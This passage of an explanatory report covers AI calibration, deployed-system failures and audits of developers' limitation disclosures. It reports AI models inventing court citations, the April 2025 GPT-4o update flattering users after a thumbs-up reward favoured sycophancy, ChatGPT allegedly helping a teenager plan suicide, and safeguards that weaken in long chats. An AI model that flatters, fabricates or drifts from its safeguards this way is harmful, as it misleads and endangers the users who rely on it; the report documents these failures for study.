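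The penalty shouldn't lead a model to give bad answers just because it can confidently label them as bad. With the best choice of *c*, the average reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model still earns the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. In theory, then, a developer can improve calibration without losing accuracy.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this works in practice. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing methods that train for accuracy and calibration together can't cure overconfidence without noticeably reducing performance. The paper proposes a competing method that separates the two goals, so its assessment of the combined methods may be biased.

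*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) found no such loss with a different method. The method ranked a model's possible answers by the model's own confidence and used the ranking as the reward, with no human labels. Calibration improved without harming accuracy on simple mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and models that began with poor calibration improved substantially on both. These tasks are much easier than competition mathematics, which may explain why the results differ.

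Supervised training on example answers may also repair some of the damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with Qwen3-4B, a small open model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. After supervised training, its calibration error averaged 0.034 across seven benchmarks, compared with 0.135 when the same starting model instead received further reinforcement learning on the same data. Its confidence also separated right from wrong answers better after supervised training, with an AUROC of 0.879 against 0.809.

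The further reinforcement learning improved accuracy and slightly reduced the calibration error, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make calibration worse. The results come from the kinds of task in the training data, so a developer would need to test the model on new kinds of task, where Kadavath and colleagues' models did poorly, before relying on its confidence in general use.

### How people respond to confident answers

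Better calibration helps users only if they notice the model's confidence and act on it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025) for the finding that users adjust their trust to how confident a model seems. They also cite other studies finding that people are likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a right one that sounds hesitant. Poorly calibrated wording can therefore hide errors and make users waste time checking good answers. Hedging every answer avoids neither problem, because users can't tell which doubts to take seriously.

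A model's wording may not match its internal probabilities, so improving the probabilities alone may not help a user who reads the model's text or software that acts on it.

People are also poor at catching errors without help. Zhou and colleagues asked participants to judge whether models' answers were right, and let them say they were unsure. Easy sums and many of the anagrams, which anyone can check quickly, were the only questions on which participants rarely accepted wrong answers as right. On harder questions, they could see the difficulty but still often accepted a wrong answer.

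Most participants were not experts, and a geographer might have caught more of the mistakes about cities. The study also compared levels of difficulty rather than confident and hesitant versions of the same answer, so it can't show how many of the errors people would have caught if the models had expressed doubt. It does show that human review is a weak safeguard when the reviewer lacks the knowledge the question requires.

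### Search and longer answers

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall without web search, but many people now use models that can search. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helped commercial chatbots decline questions about invented terms, probably because it found no matches, though they didn't measure how often this happened. They expect search to help less with rare terms that do appear on a few pages, and in languages with less material online. Privacy or security concerns may also prevent some hospitals and government agencies from allowing search.

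Knowledge and calibration still matter when search is available. A model needs enough knowledge to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", which a model with poor knowledge might look up as "Multi Client Persistence" when the user clearly means "Model Context Protocol". An overconfident model may not search at all. A hallucination rate of 4% without search therefore doesn't give the error rate of the finished product, which might be lower or higher depending on how the model uses its tools and what people ask.

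The results also rely heavily on two formats, multiple-choice questions and questions with a short factual answer. These are convenient because each response is either right or wrong and it is clear what the confidence refers to. But people often ask for longer responses. Suppose a reply contains 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so nearly two in three such replies will contain an error even though the model is well calibrated on every claim. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that researchers haven't yet agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for longer text.

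Agents that work in many steps are harder still to assess. An overconfident mistake at an early step affects everything that follows, and a test that compares only the final answer with the final confidence will miss it. Agents can also take actions to which the model assigns a very low probability. Calibration error averages over everything the model does, so a developer who wants to know how often a rare and harmful action will occur needs the methods that Jones, Angell and their colleagues developed for estimating small probabilities.

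## Deployed systems: incidents, court cases and usage figures

Researchers can calculate a failure rate in an experiment because they know how many questions they asked. Failures of deployed models become known through courts, regulators and complaints, and usually nobody has counted the uses that went well, so the failure rate is unknown. Real cases can still show how a wrong answer harmed the person who relied on it, which experiments can't.

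### Invented citations in court

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against the airline Avianca and filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the judge and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the fakes instead of promptly correcting the record.

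The case appears in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in April 2025. Charlotin normally adds a case when a court finds or implies that someone relied on material an AI system made up. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

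Most of the people caught in the United States were representing themselves. On 12 October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries involving such people and 587 involving lawyers. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases, about one in five. Among the lawyers' entries that gave a dollar amount, the median was $3,000, including any legal fees the court awarded. Some entries record only a warning.

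Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the law firms in 114 American cases with court orders dated from June 2023 to 7 October 2025. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. These figures don't account for how many court documents small firms file, so they don't show that small firms are more careless. If small firms file 90% of all documents, they would produce about 90% of the AI-tainted filings even if they were as careful as large firms. ChatGPT featured in 18 of the 34 cases where the tool was identified, but this may only reflect its popularity.

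The database misses many cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, gives three reasons: many fakes go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the fakes they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to search. The count also depends on the rules for inclusion. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 British cases in October by including suspected ones. Charlotin had listed 59 some months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

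The number of court cases involving hallucinated filings seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and doesn't consider such filings a major problem overall.

The recent counts are probably too low, however, because Charlotin finds some cases months after the decision. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of the 2,334 decisions date from before 2026. Adding the first quarter and half of the second gives roughly 1,630 decisions by 17 May, but the database listed only 1,455 on that date, so Charlotin must have found about 175 of them later. A similar number of late additions could erase the drop of 59 between the second and third quarters.

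The number of bad filings could hold steady even if the tools had improved, if people were using AI for many more filings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the complaints (the documents that open lawsuits) examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. *The New Pro Se* (2026) uses a simpler measure based on vocabulary and sentence length, and reports a net increase of 9.8% in complaints flagged as AI-like in federal civil cases.

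These estimates depend heavily on how AI text is detected. The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints as its settings changed. They calibrated their own method on filings from Charlotin's database because those almost certainly involved AI. That method could miss AI drafts that careful lawyers have edited, since these may not resemble the filings of people who got caught.

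UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up documents before answering. Those rates don't show what share of court filings contain such errors, because a lawyer may ask dozens of questions for one brief and may check every answer or none. One Louisiana lawyer learned that his draft contained fabricated quotations, asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that either were fabricated or misrepresented earlier rulings.

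### Wrong answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study organised by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, counted good answers as well as bad ones. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about current affairs to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, and each asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The broadcasters collected answers in 14 languages in May and June 2025, and 271 journalists rated them without knowing which assistant had written them.

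Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of 2,709 answers, and significant inaccuracies in 20%. The most common problem was poor sourcing, at 31%, which included links to pages that didn't support the claim. Gemini raised the overall figure, because 76% of its answers had a significant problem, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants together. All four had similar rates of significant inaccuracies, between 18% and 22%.

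The choice of questions also affected the results. 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different list of 30 questions could therefore have produced a very different average. The organisers favoured stories that most of the broadcasters had covered, and didn't choose questions for their difficulty.

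The assistants stated some of the errors confidently. Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died on 21 April 2025. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this a misconception, perhaps from science fiction, although two astronauts had recently spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions individual broadcasters added.

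The broadcasters had a stake in the result because they compete with these assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. But project teams checked every significant problem journalists reported, which should have removed some unfair ratings. The broadcasters also lifted their technical blocks on AI companies during the test, so assistants may have less access to their reporting in ordinary use.

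The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and in its own results the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the organisers had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably covered fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. The share with significant inaccuracies fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

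*Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish readership research organisation repeated the study and presented similar results in January 2026. The EBU (2025) had said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures (*EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, Advanced Television, 2026). The 45% figure therefore applies to products that their developers have since replaced, some before the study appeared.

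The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey. Only 4% of respondents said they often or always clicked through to the original source, which suggests that bad sourcing usually goes unnoticed. But the 4% appears to be a share of all respondents, including the large majority who don't get news from chatbots, so the share among users could be several times higher.

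### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, is unusually specific about how human judgements contributed to the failure.

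The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose an honest reply beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main signal but loses by 3 points on users' ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the honest reply still wins by 0.4 overall. At a weight of 0.5, it loses by 0.5, and training starts to favour flattery.

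OpenAI's tests before releasing the update generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it measured whether people liked an answer. Experiments on sycophancy had already shown that people sometimes like being agreed with when they are wrong. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on users' approval. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs ratings probably contributed but haven't been shown to be the only cause. OpenAI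 also didn't report how many replies were sycophantic.

### Users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users the company had recently reported.

The estimate is sensitive to small errors in detection. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The system could also miss people who express themselves indirectly. OpenAI called the analysis initial and warned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers significantly.

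The 1.2 million people may have been in danger, and most of them may have received a good reply. OpenAI also reported that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the 9% failure rate can't be applied to the 1.2 million.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken over long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules after many more messages. Tests that use a single message can't detect this weakening, and neither can the triage tests on ChatGPT Health.

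OpenAI published that statement on the day that Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in a California court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that over months of conversation ChatGPT became his confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his suicide. The statement is useful to plaintiffs because it supports the claim that the product was defective. OpenAI also wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time", which suggests that the company knew about it before August.

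OpenAI filed its response in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said the chatbot had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that he had been at risk long before he used it. The case was then at an early stage, and each document gives one side's account, not a court's findings.

The 100 referrals are relevant, but they don't fully answer the allegation. OpenAI has said that in long conversations its chatbot can give the right advice at first and later stop giving it, so the same conversation could contain many good replies and a few disastrous ones. A court can examine the full transcript, but even if it finds for the Raines on every point, the case would establish what happened to one user and not how often it happens.

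### A recall over school buses

In December 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, filed a recall with a regulator for about 3,000 vehicles because its software could let them drive past stopped school buses. Drivers in the United States must normally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The remedy was a software update, so the cars didn't have to return to a workshop.

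American law requires a vehicle manufacturer to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. The notice must describe the defect, the number of vehicles involved and the remedy. It stays on a public record, where outsiders can compare it with later events. A chatbot developer, by contrast, can mostly decide what to put in the limitations section of a system card.

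The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year, and said at least five happened after Waymo updated its software. The district's cameras recorded the violations, so the count did not depend on complaints from passengers or bystanders.

Cars rarely encounter stopped school buses, but a mistake near one could kill a child. The 19 violations alone don't give a failure rate, because the rate depends on whether Waymo's cars had encountered 100 stopped buses or 10,000. The number of recalled vehicles doesn't give one either, because it includes every car with the faulty software, even those that have never encountered a school bus.

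### What users report

Most failures never reach a court or a regulator, but users discuss some of them online. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit discussions of seven chatbot families from November 2022 to June 2025, keeping 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments after filtering. They used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the problems into seven categories from a US government framework. Problems with validity and reliability, the category that includes hallucination, were the most common. Discussions of Claude were more often about security, and discussions of Gemini more often about privacy.

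The sample over-represents enthusiasts, because 31 of the 51 forums were about AI. It also over-represents stories that other users found interesting, because Li and colleagues started from top-ranked posts. A funny or outrageous mistake probably attracts more votes than a slightly wrong tax calculation. The differences between chatbots may therefore reflect who uses each one and what they like to discuss.

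Confident errors are probably under-represented, because a user who believes a false answer has no reason to complain. People in crisis may also avoid discussing it in public, and those who suffer the worst outcomes may be unable to. The sorting adds some error too, since GPT-4.1-mini chose the same category as the researchers for 87% of a sample of 200 items. That is adequate for the common categories, but the sample contains few examples for checking the rare ones.

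Public incident databases have similar gaps. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 101 new incidents over three months (numbers 1153 to 1253). They ranged from scams using fake videos to chatbots putting young people at risk. Someone had to notice each incident and connect it to an AI system, so the total depends on public attention as well as how often AI systems fail.

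One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, and figures such as 800 million weekly users show how many people might be exposed to it. To calculate a failure rate, someone must also count the relevant uses, including those that went well. Waymo could count how often its cars met a stopped bus, and OpenAI could have clinicians review a random sample of conversations about suicide. Courts would have to check the citations in a random sample of filings, since no company has a record of all filings.

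## Surveys and audits of limitation statements

When a model harms someone, it matters whether its developer or anyone else had warned of the weakness. Researchers have examined thousands of papers and model cards to find out how often such warnings appear, what they cover and how specific they are.

### Limitations sections in research papers

ACL and EMNLP are two leading conferences on natural language processing, the field that produces much of the research on language models. EMNLP made a "Limitations" section compulsory for accepted papers in 2022, and ACL did so in 2023. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,067 of these sections from papers published between 2020 and 2025.

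The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, to label each passage with codes such as "scope limitation" or "future work". The model could suggest a new code when none fitted. The researchers reviewed these suggestions in groups before changing the list, which grew from 25 codes to 50. They didn't check every label, but they coded 150 sections by hand to test the approach. The model found about 81% of the codes that people had agreed on, and about 83% of the codes it assigned were correct. That is accurate enough to show broad trends, but small differences between rare codes could come from labelling errors.

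When limitations sections were optional, fewer than 10% of papers had one. At EMNLP 2022, 97.8% did, and by EMNLP 2025 every paper did. Among the 15,944 papers accepted after the section became mandatory, researchers found only 45 with no paragraph on limitations anywhere.

Authors can follow a rule requiring a limitations section without admitting any limitations. In 2025, 90 papers (1.4%) had a limitations section in which the model detected no limitation. Some of these sections only proposed future work. For example, an author might write that other languages "remain to be explored" without saying that the study tested only English.

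The sections now cover more kinds of limitation in about the same space. From ACL 2020 to EMNLP 2025, the average number of kinds rose from 1.6 to 3.0, while the median length went from 142 words to 139. That leaves about 46 words for each limitation, which is enough to name a problem but seldom enough to estimate its effect on the results.

Statements about limited scope appeared in about 30% of the sections in 2020 and more than 65% in 2025. The fastest-growing kind warned that results might not apply to models larger than those tested. But the early figures come from very few papers. Subtracting the papers published under the rule leaves only about 220 to 260 sections from before it, all by authors who chose to include one. Thaeprasit and colleagues say their data can't show whether the rule caused the increase or researchers had more trouble affording tests on the largest models.

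A limitation of a study isn't necessarily a weakness of the model. A paper that tests a model only in English provides no evidence about its performance in Welsh, which may be just as good. The rise in scope statements therefore shows that researchers often leave rare inputs untested, but not that models fail on them more often.

Papers written only by people at large companies mentioned limited scope less often than papers with no large-company authors (56.6% against 63.6%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Company researchers may be less candid, but they may also have the money to test more models and languages, and so have fewer limits to report. Separating these explanations would require comparing what each paper tested with what it claimed.

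### How authors present their limitations

The order of remarks within a section can also affect how serious a limitation seems. Thaeprasit and colleagues recorded which other remarks came directly before or after a limitation. They shuffled the order of the codes within each paper 2,000 times to find out what chance alone would produce. The percentages in the table are shares of all non-limitation remarks in that position.

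| Remark | Position | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future work | After a limitation | 40.2% | 32.8% |
| Reasons for the limitation | After a limitation | 19.7% | 17.0% |
| Steps taken to reduce the problem | After a limitation | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Strong results | After a limitation | 4.5% | 11.8% |
| Strong results | Before a limitation | 17.5% | 11.8% |

Authors tend to put good results before a limitation and plans or reasons after it. When the limitation was that a method had performed poorly, strong results made up 23.3% of the other remarks directly before it. This order may soften the admission, but it is also a natural way to write, since readers who learn of a problem will want to know what the author plans to do about it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't infer intent from the order, and caution that their analysis measures what authors say, which may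 differ from what is true.

Interviews provide some evidence of what authors leave out. In *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022), 30 researchers tried out exercises for identifying and describing limitations; 26 gave interviews and four answered a survey. More than half of the participants raised the fear that disclosing limitations would make reviewers more likely to reject a paper. One reported listing only three or four limitations per paper, partly to avoid admitting too many to reviewers. Another had left out limitations that could harm society, because other papers in the field didn't mention such harms. A third said that researchers exaggerate how widely their results apply because reviewers value general results.

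The participants were mostly volunteers recruited through social media, so the study can't be used to estimate how many researchers withhold limitations. It also took place before the two conferences made a limitations section compulsory. Under that rule, authors no longer risk standing out by including the section, but those who admit a serious flaw may still worry about how reviewers will react.

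A short limitations section may reflect caution, lack of space or inexperience as well as concealment. One participant argued that speculative warnings can do harm, and compared them to the decades of advice against various activities during pregnancy that had no evidence of risk behind it. Others had trouble fitting everything into the page limit or deciding which problems were serious. Junior researchers found it harder to recognise limitations, and some experienced researchers who felt confident about doing so could name only one kind, such as a lack of generality.

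### Which weaknesses get studied

Kostikova and colleagues surveyed papers that discuss the limitations of language models and not just those of a study, so their survey bears more directly on the weaknesses of models. They grouped the papers by topic and tracked each topic from 2022 to early 2025, reporting results separately for preprints and for papers from selected conferences.

Among the preprints, the shares of papers on security, alignment with human values, and models that combine text with images all rose. The share on generalization fell from about 35% in the second quarter of 2022 to 20%, and the share on bias fell from nearly 25% to about 13%. Among the conference papers, only the share on trouble with long texts showed a statistically significant increase.

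Of the three weaknesses, failure on rare cases belongs mostly under generalization. Generalization's share of papers on limitations fell, but this doesn't mean that researchers lost interest, because those papers became about 28 times as common among all the preprints collected. A topic that fell from 35% to 20% of them would still have become about 16 times as common overall.

Two topics cover confident error, hallucination and overconfidence. Hallucination's share of all preprints about language models more than tripled in 2023. Its share of research on limitations rose and then levelled off, with no statistically significant trend over the whole period. The share for overconfidence changed little.

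Dependence on human labels doesn't appear as a separate topic. One likely reason is that papers describe the problems bad labels cause without tracing them to the labels. A researcher who studies flattery, for instance, may write about alignment without mentioning the people who graded the training answers. A topic count can therefore make label dependence look less important than it is.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

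Model cards are meant for people who will use a model, so their limitations sections should be more practical. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them had a card, though those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers used keywords to detect each standard section. They found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards but one on limitations in only 17.4%, or about 5,600 cards, which is 7.5% of all the models. Among the cards of the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section. A keyword search can miss a warning in another part of the card, so these figures may be somewhat low.

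Disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is "not intended for production", appeared in 89.2% of the limitations sections for the 100 most popular models, compared with 11.6% of those across all cards. Users can learn from a disclaimer what the developer doesn't recommend, but not which inputs cause the model to fail. Only 27.2% of all the limitations sections discussed limitations of the model itself, and 30.1% discussed limitations of its data.

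A researcher at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending only about 40 minutes on each. Downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models whose cards stayed the same. This gives developers little reason to fear that a fuller card will drive users away, but it doesn't show that admitting weaknesses attracts users, because the new cards covered much more than limitations.

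More models now have model cards. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of the models on Hugging Face had one and that the median length was 238 words. The shortest card contained 11 characters, so a model with a card may still lack useful documentation.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Anyone can download and modify such models. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% had cards with safety information. The safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, and didn't describe how the developer had tested the model or what failures the tests had found.

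These researchers measured each card's coverage of safety by counting related keywords. The count had almost no relation to a model's popularity, but it varied a lot by developer. Cards from Meta and Google contained many such words, whereas cards for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, contained few. A card with few warnings may therefore reflect the developer's usual style more than the model's safety. Keyword counts are also a crude measure, because a passing mention of privacy counts as much as a page of test results.

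The lack of a relation with popularity doesn't contradict the 2022 data. Liang and colleagues compared the top 100 models with all the others, including thousands that hardly anyone used, while Chae and colleagues compared popular models with one another.

Puhlfürß and colleagues closely read ten model cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five from models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. Four of the praised cards and two of the trending ones assessed the model's risks. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that studies of praised cards give too favourable a picture of the cards people are likely to encounter.

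### Scoring companies

Leading developers publish much longer documents than a typical model card, and researchers have tried to score how complete they are. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) first graded 100 Hugging Face model cards on 11 subjects, marking each subject as detailed, only mentioned or absent. Most cards described the model's design and test results in detail. Many mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth.

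They then built an automated system to score 50 models from leading companies and smaller developers. It searched the web for public documents about each model, and three language models voted on whether each checklist item was detailed, mentioned or absent. The whole evaluation cost less than $3, so it is easy to repeat, but a majority vote doesn't remove errors that the voting models share. The number of checklist items is also inconsistent, with 23 in the text and 36 in the table.

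The checklist gives four of its 100 points for information about hallucinations. Together, the 50 models lost 62% of these points (124 of 200). They lost 74% of the points for information about deceptive behaviour (148 of 200). The checklist has no separate item for calibration or the quality of human labels, so a developer could get full marks without discussing either.

The best-known index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how each company built its main model, the model itself and how people use it. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers gathered the information for the other six, with some help from AI agents whose findings they checked.

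The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. The indicators had changed since the previous edition, so greater secrecy doesn't explain all of the fall. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a news article from October 2026 that still treats this edition as current, includes the same caveat. But some companies did become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training computing power in 2024 but not in 2025.

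The 2025 index gives no separate result for limitations, because Wan and colleagues merged that category with risks and trustworthiness. The combined category's five indicators cover which risks the company considered, how it tested for them, whether outsiders could repeat the tests, and which outside groups took part. A company could probably earn most of these points by discussing cyberattacks and biological weapons, without mentioning that its model makes up facts such as people's birthdays.

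Other indicators are more relevant to the three weaknesses. Several cover the people who produce training data, including their instructions and pay. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, so outsiders know little about the labels behind most leading models. Another indicator covers the overlap between training data and tests, which no company disclosed adequately.

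The two scoring systems can disagree widely about the same company. xAI shared last place in the index with 14 points, but Mamirov and colleagues put it among the leading developers, at about 80%. The main reason is probably that the systems weight topics differently. The automated checklist gives 45 of its 100 points to safety tests and severe risks, whereas the index has five indicators for risks and 34 for data, computing power and other resources. xAI may also have published more between the two evaluations. A company's overall score is therefore a poor guide to how candid it is about its models' weaknesses, and a reader would do better to look up the individual items.

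### What the law requires

Much of this disclosure is voluntary, but some laws now require it. According to Chae and colleagues, the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) require developers to disclose safety risks. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the California law took effect on 1 January 2026.

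These requirements to disclose safety risks apply mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, above 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. Most models on Hugging Face are probably far below both thresholds. The requirements may also leave out ordinary weaknesses, such as overconfidence about obscure facts, unless the developer considers them a safety matter.

The AI Act has separate documentation rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Mamirov and colleagues used these rules, set out in Annex IV, as one basis for their checklist. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

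### Checking whether a statement is true

Auditors can score thousands of documents quickly because they check only whether a statement is present and how detailed it is. Checking whether it is true takes much more work. When OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores in September 2026, the system card contained detailed medical results both before and after the correction, so an audit of completeness would probably have given both versions the same mark.

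To check a reported failure rate, an outsider usually needs the model, the test questions and the exact instructions given to the model. The transparency index comes closest to such a check by asking whether companies publish the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests. Companies often don't provide enough detail. When they do, the index awards the point even if no one has tried to repeat the test.

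Omissions are harder to interpret, because a missing warning could mean that the model lacks the weakness, that nobody looked for it or that someone chose not to mention it. The interviews for *REAL ML* show that researchers sometimes withhold limitations they know about. But OpenAI didn't measure sycophancy in its deployment tests before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so even if it had listed every weakness it knew of in that version, it might have left sycophancy out.

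## When a self-reported limitation supports a claim about a systemic weakness

Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, because they have the training data, the unpublished test results and the early versions that failed. Admitting a weakness can also hurt them, since customers may leave and opponents in court may quote the admission. When a company reports a fault in its own product, it is therefore often reasonable to infer that the fault is real. The strength of that inference depends on how much the admission hurt the company and how widely the reader applies it.

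### Admissions in law

American courts use the same reasoning in one of their rules on hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of what it asserts. Courts normally exclude hearsay, but Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception when the speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to him that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. According to the official notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), the exception is based on the assumption that people don't make statements that damage themselves without good reason to think them true.

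A statement can look damaging and still help the speaker. The notes give the example of a suspect in custody who confesses and also implicates someone else, perhaps to win favour with the authorities. Some developers' admissions also help the developer. For example, Anthropic reported weaknesses that limit Claude Opus 5.5's usefulness for making novel weapons, and those weaknesses supported a lower risk rating.

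Someone suing a developer would normally rely on Rule 801(d)(2) instead. It lets one side use the other side's own statements against it, including statements by employees about matters within their jobs, so it would probably cover a system card. The rule doesn't require any guarantee that the statements are trustworthy. In 2011 the rule-makers stopped calling them "admissions", because a statement can qualify even if it admitted nothing and did the speaker no harm at the time. A text from U.S. Courts quotes a commentator who called such statements "among the least trustworthy of all proof admissible at trial", though the text calls that an overstatement. The rule might let a jury hear OpenAI's acknowledgement that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but the jury would still have to decide how much the acknowledgement proves.

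By contrast, under Rule 407, an injured person can't use safety improvements a company made after the injury to prove that the company was negligent, that its product was defective or that it should have given a warning. The notes in Justia's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2010) give two reasons. An improvement isn't really an admission, because a careful company might also make one after an accident that wasn't its fault. More importantly, courts don't want to discourage companies from making their products safer. A court may still admit the improvement as evidence for another purpose, such as showing that a safer design was feasible when the company denies it.

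The protection covers later changes to warnings and designs but generally not reviews or studies that follow an accident, according to vLex's *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*. If a chatbot harmed someone and its developer then added a warning to the system card, a court might exclude the warning but admit the developer's investigation. Texas limits the protection further. Under *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*, a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect can be used to prove the defect.

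Rule 407 applies only in court, but the first reason behind it is also relevant to other readers. A new safeguard may be a response to a known failure or just an improvement. An explanation of what went wrong, such as OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, is much better evidence of an earlier fault.

### The weight of an admission in numbers

A report of a weakness should change a reader's mind more the less often developers report that weakness in models that don't have it. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30% of models have a particular weakness. Developers report it for 60% of the models that have it and, through error or excess caution, for 5% of those that don't. Among 1,000 models, 300 have the weakness, and developers report it for 180 of them. They also report it for 35 of the 700 models without it. So 180 of the 215 reports, or about 84%, are correct.

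Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after a report = odds before × P(report | weakness) / P(report | no weakness)

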